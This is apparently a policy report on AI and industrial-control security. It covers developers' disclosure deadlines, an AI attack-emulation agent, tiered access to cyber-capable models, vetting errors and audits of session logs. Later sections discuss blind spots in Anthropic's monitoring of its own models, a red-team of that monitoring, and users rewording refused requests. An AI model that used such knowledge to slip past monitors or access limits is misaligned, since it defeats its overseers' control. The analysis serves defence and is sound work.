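Anthropic uses hashes to address part of the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from it to the file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company publishes a hash of each finding, covering the description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the proof. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This settles arguments over who knew what and when, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real, so the vendor still needs one of the other answers.

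OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) provides for sending vendors, where possible, reproduction steps or a proof of concept (a small program that demonstrates the flaw). This is helpful for most software, but for equipment that can hurt people, a better default is to stop at the first evidence that convinces the vendor. For example, someone who has shown that an outsider can stop a PLC that controls chlorine dosing doesn't need to show that the outsider can also raise the chlorine unnoticed.

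An assistant open to everyone can explain why a piece of code looks wrong, say what evidence the vendor will want, and draft the report, but it should stop before building a demonstration of the flaw. That help should be reserved for researchers whose identity and disclosure plan someone has checked.

### A simulated attack on a water plant

The best-documented defensive project in this field produced working attacks under conditions close to those in the table. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to build ALOHA, an agent for adversary emulation, which means recreating a known attack to test defences against it.

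After an attack, defenders usually receive a written account, but they have to recreate the attack to test whether their own systems would withstand it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this usually takes weeks of work and costs tens of thousands of dollars. With ALOHA, an AI agent, the defender types in a description of the attack. The agent assembles the steps using Caldera, an existing open-source tool, and corrects its own errors. It then runs the attack against a copy of the target that is cut off from other networks. The defenders improve their protections and run the attack again.

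The team tried this in summer 2025 on a model water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. ALOHA took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when a tool the researchers had supplied failed, Claude detected the failure and switched to another known technique.

The figure of weeks for doing the work by hand is PNNL's estimate, since nobody rebuilt the same attack that way for comparison. PNNL also describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack, while Anthropic describes them as the time needed to reconstruct it. Anthropic's more modest description is probably more accurate. Neither account reports how many weaknesses the exercise uncovered or how much safer the plant was afterwards. The project does support the claim that AI makes rehearsing an attack cheap,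 which matters to small utilities that could never have afforded a reconstruction before. PNNL points out that a company that has paid for a reconstruction has little incentive to share it, and a cheaper one might be easier to give away.

The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The skill that helped the defenders would also help an attacker, but the work was defensible because it took place in an isolated laboratory with known users.

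AI may also make it worthwhile to protect rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, told Alspach that only 12 of some systems may exist in the world, too few for anyone to develop a security product for them. He thinks AI agents can now tailor protections to such systems.

### AI-found flaws in industrial components

There is less public evidence of AI finding new flaws in industrial products. Anthropic's programme covers open-source software, so it misses most of what runs inside a PLC, but it does cover some of the components that vendors build in. One of its published findings is a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library for OPC UA, which is a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. The public CVE catalogue also has 13 entries from the programme for wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices.

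When a shared library has a flaw, its maintainers fix it once, but each vendor that uses the library then has to add the fix to its own products and test them, and each plant has to install the update. A plant's operator may not know that its equipment contains the library. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin warns that a flaw in a common component can expose many sites at once, including some that can't shut down on the vendor's timetable.

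### The AI developers' disclosure policies

AI developers that find flaws on this scale have had to decide when to publish them. Anthropic gives vendors and maintainers 90 days for flaws it reports before 1 January 2027 and much less time for flaws it reports later, while OpenAI sets no deadline.

| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, and 14 more if a fix is under way | No fixed time, and usually only with the vendor's consent |
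| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| If the vendor doesn't answer | An outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | May tell CISA, similar bodies or the public |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after a patch, or longer if installing it is unusually complex | No set period |
| Check before reporting | Generally a human researcher | A security engineer |

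The shorter deadlines presumably reflect a worry that if Claude can find a flaw, somebody else's model soon will. OpenAI's approach is easier on vendors that need time, but it reduces the pressure on slow vendors that deadlines were originally meant to create.

A disclosure deadline works only if the finder keeps to it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being published, and another 168 that would reach it in the next 30 days. VulnCheck also complained that the policy appeared to contradict itself. Anthropic has published many more findings since, but vendors will have noticed that it can miss its own deadline.

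Secrecy rules can also stop a finding from reaching the people who need it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for security work but at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. This change brought the programme closer to the norm of telling whoever can fix the flaw.

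### More reports than people can handle

Finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026 show where the work piles up:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Only about one reported flaw in eight has a patch. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for that. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been through the check and reached a maintainer, so roughly 4,100 more were waiting, though some of these are duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix. A store of confirmed, unreported flaws would be valuable to any intruder.

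Maintainers are under pressure. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects under a 90-day limit, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Resilient Cyber reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for data centres, issued 20 advisories in one quarter of 2026, up from two in all of 2025. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with any project before sending it a large batch of findings. It has also admitted that many of its reported findings duplicated each other.

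Makers of control equipment haven't published comparable figures, but a small team could fall behind quickly. Suppose a PLC vendor can handle ten reports a month and starts to receive 20. The queue grows by ten a month, so a report that arrives after one month waits a month before anyone looks at it, and one that arrives after three months waits three. The vendor would miss a 30-day deadline on nearly every report after the first month, and a 90-day deadline after the third. The longer deadline gives the vendor two more months before it needs more people or faster methods.

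AI can speed up some of this work. Anthropic includes a suggested fix in its vulnerability reports where it can, and a vendor can use a model to sort reports and find duplicates. But someone still has to test each new version on real controllers, which takes as long as it did before.

CISA would have to handle some of the excess. If a vendor doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic's policy is to take the finding to an outside coordinator. For control systems in the United States, that is normally CISA, which is already short of staff. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) notes that CISA would typically have taken a leading role in working out how infrastructure operators could benefit from such a model. In June, around 20 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, founded Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. It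 may well relieve the maintainers of shared libraries, but it can't test a vendor's PLC.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case is the clearest test so far of disclosure at this speed. Calif reported its findings to the PHP Foundation in August, after working through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The people involved kept the flaws private for about two months and prepared the largest web hosts before the patches came out on 21 October.

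The flaws did not stay entirely secret. Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), found the reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. InfoQ reported in *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) that Amazon did record an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches. Someone had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently.

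Many operators took their websites offline as a precaution. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that attackers made millions of attempts within a day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October. Some attacks succeeded later, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of them.

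Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether PHP2Shell was a real emergency or an overreaction. The precautions may have helped to produce the quiet outcome, so that outcome doesn't settle the question. Whittaker credits both the coordination and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit, and he expects patching of the remaining servers to go on for some time. The repair was also slower than it looked from outside, because the foundation had known of one of the flaws since 2024 and stalled over a fix (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

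### A deadline for equipment that waits a year

Even so, a website's owner could go offline for a day, install the patch, and put the old version back if something broke. The water works can't do that, because its technicians can't switch off the chlorine until the vendor is ready. A few large hosts could also protect many sites at once, whereas the dosing PLC has thousands of separate owners, and telling them all in advance would be much the same as publishing the flaw.

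Suppose Claude finds a serious flaw in a library inside the PLC. Under Anthropic's 2027 timetable, the maintainers might patch it on day 30, and the full details could follow on day 60. If the PLC's vendor starts work when the library's patch appears and needs 90 days to adapt and test it, the vendor's patch arrives on day 120. A plant with one outage a year then waits six months on average to install it, until about day 300. By then, the details would have been public for eight months.

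A 90-day deadline would give the vendor more time, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the longest delay is at the plant, which has to wait for an outage to install the patch. If plants' annual outages are spread evenly over the year, only 8% of plants will have one within 30 days of the vendor's patch, 25% within 90 days, and 90% within about 330 days.

The warning and the technical details should come out on separate dates. The warning, with a workaround, can come out after 30 or 45 days even if there is no patch, because a plant can unplug a modem without an outage. The details should wait until about a year after the vendor's patch. Anthropic's policy allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually complex to install, and control equipment ought to qualify by default. Companies that write detection rules may need the details sooner, and can get them under the sector's sharing labels.

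Even if the details of a flaw are withheld, attackers can use AI to work it out from the patch. Wieczorek estimates that tailoring an attack takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", a tiny fraction of what Forescout's test took. The real figure is probably falling towards his. As it falls, withholding details will give plants less time, and they will depend more on early warning.

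## How access tiers for this sector could be designed

Some of the help that plant staff and researchers want from AI is safe to give only to people whose identity and authority have been verified. An access tier is a level of AI capability that a developer grants after such a check. OpenAI and Anthropic both have tiers for general cybersecurity work, and a scheme for industrial plants could borrow much of their design.

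### OpenAI's Daybreak Access

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to check who was asking for cybersecurity help. A request to find flaws in "my code" could come from someone fixing a system or someone planning to break into it, and safeguards that stopped intruders also hindered legitimate work.

By June the programme had three levels. Ordinary users could get help reviewing code and patching. Approved defenders could also get help confirming flaws, analysing malware and writing detection rules. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks, including penetration tests and exploit development. OpenAI limited all three levels to systems the user owned or had explicit permission to test.

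OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access and given it two tiers, Blue and Red, which seem to keep the division between defence and authorised attack. Each tier's permissions also depend on the model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red approval. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

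Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves who is signing in and holds a secret that nobody can copy off it. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get a key. Organisations apply separately.

These rules fit a company with a security department better than a town with two technicians. If the town has registered its email domain with OpenAI, a technician with an address at that domain can't switch on the account security required of individuals and has to wait for the town to apply. The June rules also restricted access to an organisation's own approved staff, so the town couldn't have shared its access with the contractor who maintains the dosing PLC.

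Applicants have little recourse if the check goes wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. In at least one case, OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries. These included organisations in power and water, which the company said had not been well represented in the first group. It estimated that, for most of the 200 or so partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water works could never affect that many,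 though an attack on a company whose controllers run thousands of plants might.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it couldn't easily comply in any other way. Selected organisations got Mythos 5 back about two weeks later (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

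A plant that relied on Mythos 5 to watch for intruders would have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own. Mustard's rule is that each level of a plant should keep working when the levels above it fail, and this rule should cover AI services too.

In October Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to many more applicants and divided it into three tiers. The table combines the company's description with a Russian news report, *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude* (Antipov, 2026).

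| Tier | Who may apply | Purpose | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, including infrastructure operators, and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing detection rules, confirming flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations with official permission to test systems such as power grids | Those tests | Jointly with US authorities |

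Antipov also reports a test comparing the tiers, in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack scenarios. The ordinary safeguards blocked all of them immediately. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and Claude completed 34 of the 50. Someone who lies their way into Defense Access therefore gains little help with a whole attack, but Red Team Access would help them a lot. This suggests that the two tiers don't need equally strict checks.

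An organisation applies once, and its administrator decides which employees get access. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or questions. Anthropic says its identity check doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences or employee badges. That makes it harder to pose as someone else, but a genuine passport doesn't show that its holder works at a water plant or has permission to test anything there.

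### Who can use the strongest models now

As of December 2026, vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with safeguards that block or limit risky work. So the vetting mostly controls which safeguards apply to a user.

Utilities and makers of control equipment can apply to the verification programme, and all three of its tiers include Mythos models. Even an independent researcher can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) extended the offer on 30 November to American public bodies that use Amazon's separate government cloud. A town-owned water works might count as a public body, but it has no security team and probably no account on that cloud.

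On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to the people who defend operational technology. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that its partners include the equipment makers Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, as well as Dragos and Nozomi Networks. Anthropic said the program would start small, with a few providers trying out what works. It also said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators.

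Small utilities are therefore formally eligible, but most of the practical help goes to larger organisations. Some of these serve small utilities, which may benefit indirectly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to put Mythos 5 inside partners' security tools. A town that buys such a tool could use some of the model's abilities without applying for access. OpenAI's June rules prevented this in its own programme by barring customers from building their special access into products for others.

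### What the industry has asked for

IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology, security and financial firms called in August for governments, AI developers and security vendors to give infrastructure operators more access to defensive models. The security firms among them have products to sell to those operators, but that doesn't make the request unreasonable.

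The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group whose members include sellers of OT security, published a longer set of demands, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, on 17 November. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on better basic security, AI-enabled defences for control systems, and resilience, meaning the ability to keep going during a disruption. The coalition wants resilience to become a central aim of American policy on AI security.

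The IT Nerd (2026) reports that the coalition also wants closer cooperation between AI developers, government and operators, and more money for operators that lack it. The coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. That is a reason to want AI-enabled defences but also to be careful with them, because a plant that can't run by hand for long has little to fall back on if a defensive tool blocks the wrong command.

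John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the advice was all good but 15 or 20 years late. He thinks such reports underestimate how hard it is to replace old control systems, or even to separate them from other networks. He is right that a better model won't replace an old PLC, but plants like the ones he describes depend on compensating controls, and an assistant can help staff choose and document those without any special access.

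### A proposal for three tiers

The scheme in the table is a proposal and does not describe any developer's programme. It applies the earlier conclusions about what AI should do for plant staff and for researchers.

| | Open tier | Plant tier | Laboratory tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone | Plant staff and their integrators | Vendors' security teams, national laboratories, response teams, and independent researchers with a record |
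| Help | Explaining advisories, hardening, general engineering | Searching a plant's own documents for weaknesses, and fitting detection rules to them | Analysing firmware and confirming flaws |
| Scope | What a stranger can safely have | One named plant | Named devices on an isolated bench, which the applicant owns or has permission to test |
| Evidence | None | An entry in a public register of utilities, or membership of a sector body, and a phone call | Authority to issue CVE numbers, official status, or credit in past advisories, and a disclosure plan |
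| Expiry | None | One year, or the end of the job or contract | Six months, or the end of the project |
| Appeal | A way to report a wrong refusal | A new reviewer within a week | A new reviewer and an outside expert |

The open tier should cover nearly everything a small plant needs day to day, including the 2 a.m. question about two chlorine readings. The plant tier is for requests that an intruder with stolen files could also make. If someone uploads a network diagram, firewall rules and a PLC program, and asks for the easiest way to reach the dosing pump, the answer could help an intruder use that route as much as it could help the plant close it. A developer should know that the person works for the plant before its model answers.

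Proof of employment is fairly easy to get because many regulators publish registers of the utilities they supervise. The developer can look up the water utility, call the number in the register rather than the one on the application, and ask the manager to confirm that the technicians work there. An information-sharing body such as WaterISAC could also confirm its own members. Membership may cost money, so it should not be the only way to qualify.

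Applicants to the laboratory tier have to show that they handle flaws responsibly. The organisation that runs the CVE catalogue authorises some vendors to issue numbers for flaws in their own products, and publishes a list of those vendors. Being on the list shows that a vendor exists, has a process for handling flaws and has a contact, though it doesn't prove that the vendor is good at security. Independent researchers can point to advisories that credit them. Newcomers without credits could apply through a university or a coordinator such as CISA.

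Working exploits would need a separate approval for each project, with the vendor's agreement, even for a team already in the laboratory tier.

No tier allows help with changing a live safety system or attacking someone else's equipment. The proposal also seems stricter than Anthropic's Specialized Access, because it rules out even authorised tests of running infrastructure.

Access should have an end date because people change jobs. A technician who leaves a waterworks in March shouldn't still be able to search its drawings in December. But a renewal date can fall during an emergency, so expiry should come with a few weeks' warning, and any plant that reports an incident should get a short extension.

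An appeal should give the applicant a reason, even if only a general one such as "we could not confirm your employer", and a chance to send better evidence. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. If the mistake was the developer's, as with OpenAI's faulty checks, the affected users should go to the front of the queue without having to reapply. They would still have access to the open tier in the meantime.

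### Small utilities, contractors and foreign applicants

The two technicians at the water works have no security department, so they probably won't be able to complete an application that asks them to describe one. The plant tier should ask them only for the name of the works, their own names and a manager who can vouch for them. Setting up the account is another obstacle. Anthropic requires an organisation's administrator to assign approved access to particular workspaces, which are separate areas of an account, and some programmes need a new one. Restricting access to particular workspaces is worth keeping because it limits what a stolen login can reach, but the developer could create the workspace itself when it approves a small plant.

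Each technician should also have a spare security key. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait on anyone who has lost every other way to sign in and uses a saved recovery code. The delay is sensible because the person asking might be a thief, but it means a plant's emergency procedure must never depend on the account.

The contractor who maintains the dosing PLC may also work for 40 other towns. A single approval for the whole company would put every town's drawings behind one login. Langner thinks Stuxnet reached Natanz through contractors. The contractor should have a separate workspace for each town, which would confirm the contract when the workspace opens, and access would end with the contract. This is tedious for the contractor, but the towns can't judge the contractor's security, and a stolen login would expose only one of them.

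Vetting alone can't secure access for foreign applicants. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and the June order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of an American model without notice. Their access matters because plants in many countries use the same controllers, so a Dutch laboratory that finds a flaw may help protect a water works in Ohio. A foreign laboratory's national cyber agency could do what CISA or a state regulator would do for an American one. The developer should publish which countries' registers and agencies it accepts. It can't promise that a government won't intervene, but it can warn foreign plants of that risk before they come to depend on the service.

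### The errors that vetting makes

Any check will let in some people it should stop and stop some it should let in. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

Malicious users admitted: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

Genuine users turned away: 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

Of the 590 people rejected, 84% are genuine, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, but the imbalance appears whenever malicious applicants are rare.

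The average can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 2,000 of the genuine applicants come from small utilities, which often lack a website or paperwork that a reviewer would recognise, and the check rejects 15% of them, or 300 people. The remaining 195 wrongful rejections fall among the other 7,900 genuine applicants, a rate of about 2.5%. The check still looks 95% accurate overall, but it is six times as likely to reject applicants from small utilities, who have the fewest alternatives. A developer should therefore publish rejection rates by type and size of applicant.

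A stricter check might stop 99% of the malicious applicants but reject 20% of the genuine ones. It would admit one malicious user instead of five and turn away 1,980 genuine users instead of 495. That is about 371 more genuine users turned away for each additional malicious user kept out (1,485 / 4). This could be justified for a tier that covers exploit development, where one malicious user might threaten every plant with a certain PLC, but not for one that covers help with detection rules, which a malicious user can hardly turn into an attack.

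Appeals involve a similar trade-off. Suppose everyone rejected by the first check appeals, and a phone call to the employer clears 90% of the genuine applicants but also 5% of the malicious ones. About 445 genuine users get in on appeal, along with roughly five malicious ones, which doubles the number of malicious users. That seems acceptable in the plant tier. In the laboratory tier, an appeal should require evidence from someone the applicant doesn't control, such as a vendor or a national agency, so that repeating the same lie doesn't work.

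### Stolen accounts

Vetting applicants doesn't prevent accounts from being stolen later. In the original example, the developer admits 9,405 genuine users and five malicious ones. If criminals steal 0.5% of those accounts in a year, they gain about 47, over nine times the number of malicious users that the vetting admitted. Not every thief would know or care what the account can do, but some criminals would buy a stolen account specifically for its access.

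This makes security keys at least as important as identity checks. A thief can trick someone into revealing a password, but a security key has to be physically present at sign-in. The laboratory tier could also follow OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber and accept requests only from the laboratory's own network addresses. The same rule would be awkward for the plant tier, because technicians answer alarms from home.

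None of this helps if an intruder takes control of a technician's computer after sign-in. The limits on the technician's access then reduce the damage, because the intruder could search the drawings of one water works but couldn't get help with firmware or with another plant. The developer also needs to monitor accounts for unusual behavior after admitting them.

### Broad or narrow access

A small group of users is easier to vet and monitor, but the strongest argument for keeping the group small is that safeguards aren't good enough yet. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. It has since released Fable models widely, but with safeguards that block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

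But the same June announcement contains the best argument for broad access. It predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The early end of that range has now arrived. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as were then in Project Glasswing. If attackers will get these abilities anyway, restricting access is useful mainly because it gives the defenders who have access a head start, and utilities without access don't get one.

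Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help determine which defenders get the best tools. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. It also worries that shutting out foreign users will push them towards open-weight models, and that attention to the most advanced models will distract from basics such as proper logins. The American water attacks of July 2026 fit that last concern.

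Splitting decisions about access between AI developers and a regulator or sector body could limit the developers' power. The regulator or sector body can confirm that an applicant runs a plant, which it knows better than any AI developer. The developer can then decide what its model may safely do for plant operators and publish that decision. Neither could admit or exclude a particular utility for commercial reasons without the other noticing.

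How broad access should be depends mostly on who can act on the help. The large gains reported so far have gone to organisations with a lot of their own software. Anthropic reports that an analyst at Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days, and that the consultancy thought a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. A water works has no such code, and if an analyst used the same model to find a flaw in its dosing PLC, only the vendor could write the patch. The town therefore gains more from the vendor's access than from its own.

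The laboratory tier can stay fairly narrow without leaving small plants worse off, provided that it includes their equipment vendors and enough independent researchers to hold those vendors to account. The plant tier should be broad, even if that admits a few malicious users, because its scope limits what they can do and a rejected utility may have nobody else to ask. Integrators are the hardest group to place because they are numerous, hold the drawings of many plants, and do much of the sector's practical security work. Approving their access one client at a time is slow, but it is probably the only way to give them generous access without trusting each of them with everything.

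## How access tiers could be audited

A developer that approves a contractor for one town at a time still has to check that the contractor uses its access only for that town. An audit can do this, but a full audit of access tiers involves four jobs that need different evidence and different auditors.

| What the audit checks | Evidence | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the right people got in | Applications, rejections, appeals, and new phone calls to a sample of plants | A state regulator |
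| Whether they stayed within their tier | Session records, compared with work at the plant or laboratory | Control-system engineers who sell nothing to either side |
| Whether the developer's monitoring works | Staged misuse, alerts and response times | An AI evaluator such as METR or AISI |
| Whether plants are safer | Exposed equipment and unfixed flaws at plants with and without access | A university, or a public audit office such as GAO |

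A body that vouches for applicants, as WaterISAC might, shouldn't also audit admissions, because it would be checking its own work.

The hardest part of the audit is testing whether access makes utilities safer, because that requires a comparison. Utilities that apply early probably care more about security than those that don't, so they would look safer even if the AI did nothing. If 200 utilities apply in the first year and the developer can set up only 100, it could choose them by lottery and compare the two groups. Suppose that a year later 20 of the 100 utilities with access still have a controller open to the internet, compared with 30 of the 100 without. The difference is ten percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 utilities in each group, the same difference would be convincing.

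### What a session record needs

A session is one conversation or task. An auditor who wants to know whether it stayed in scope needs at least six entries:

| Entry | Example from the water works |
|---|---|
| Verified person | The technician who signed in with a security key |
| Organisation | The works, as the public register names it |
| Stated purpose | Adapting a firewall rule after an advisory |
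| Equipment covered | The dosing PLC and its firewall |
| Model version and safeguards | The exact model, and the tier that applied |
| Outputs | The suggested rule, and anything the model refused to do |

Two versions of a model may answer the same request differently. Without a record of the version, an auditor can't tell whether a dangerous output came from a user's trick or from a fault that the developer has since fixed. Software can fill in some of these entries. In OpenAI's API, for example, a request gets the standard safeguards unless it names a Daybreak tier.

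CISA and its partners warn that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one. These six entries avoid most of that difficulty because they record what the model produced without explaining why.

The auditor then compares the record with a document that the user didn't write for the developer. At the water works this is the work order, the town's own note of a maintenance job. A session about the firewall on 4 March should match a firewall job around that date. A session about a type of PLC that the town doesn't own should prompt a phone call. If the two technicians don't have a work-order system, a line in the shift log is enough, and after a night-time emergency they can write it the next day.

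In the laboratory tier, the auditor can check sessions against flaw reports. If a researcher's session confirmed a flaw in a PLC, the vendor or CISA should have a report of it within a few weeks. If neither does, the researcher may have been busy or decided the result was wrong, but may also be keeping the flaw for some other use. Matching sessions to work orders won't catch an insider who writes false ones, so the auditor should also ask the manager about a few of the jobs.

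### What 3,000 clean sessions prove

Nobody can read every session, so reviewers will read a sample. Suppose they choose n sessions at random and find no misuse. If the true misuse rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/3,000, so the reviewers can rule out misuse rates above 0.1%.

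This works well for common problems, such as technicians who routinely use the plant tier for another town's equipment. It works badly for rare and severe ones. In a programme with a million sessions a year, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 sessions of misuse. An intruder with a stolen account might need only 20. The chance that 3,000 random sessions include at least one of those 20 is:

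1 − 0.997²⁰ = 0.06, or about one in 17.

To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 139,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that would keep 13 people busy for a year.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every case of misuse they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Single sessions can be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyber attack. Some of the sample should therefore be whole accounts, with one reviewer reading all of an account's sessions.

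### Targeted review and staged misuse

Reviewers also need to look where misuse is most likely or would do the most harm. They should read every session that produces a working exploit, since such sessions should be rare. Other good candidates for review are sessions about equipment outside the user's scope, sign-ins after a contract has ended, and repeated attempts to reword a refused request. Targeted review finds more misuse per hour but is a poor guide to the overall rate, so auditors should report its results separately from those of the random sample.

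Choosing which sessions to check also creates blind spots. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, mainly to catch the model misbehaving. According to the company's August 2026 description, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, one monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding tools might take an impactful action, while much smaller samples cover other traffic. A second stage filters out false alarms, and people then review about 50 cases a week. Thezvi says the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories it also discards most of the real problems. He argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have some chance of review. The same rule should apply to access tiers, because an intruder who learns which sessions nobody reviews will use those.

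An auditor can measure how much misuse a monitor misses by staging some. Testers with ordinary plant accounts would make requests outside their scope, asking about a made-up PLC so that the answers are useless to anyone. They shouldn't tell the monitoring staff when they will try. If the developer catches 45 of 50 attempts, its true detection rate for attempts of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%.

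There is a small precedent for this. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off, but it left the details out of its public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. It is reasonable to withhold these details from the public, but an auditor should have them.

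### Logs that attackers would want

A year of session logs from the water works might include its network diagram, firewall rules, and PLC program, along with the technicians' questions about every weak point that worried them. CISA and its partners caution that gathering a plant's operating data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack. Logs from the laboratory tier could be more dangerous, because they may contain working exploits.

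Deleting the logs quickly removes this danger but also destroys evidence. Intrusions in plants often take a while to discover. At the refinery that Triton hit, two months passed between the first shutdown and the one that led to an investigation. If the intruder had used an AI model and its developer had deleted sessions after 30 days, the earliest sessions would have been gone before the investigation began.

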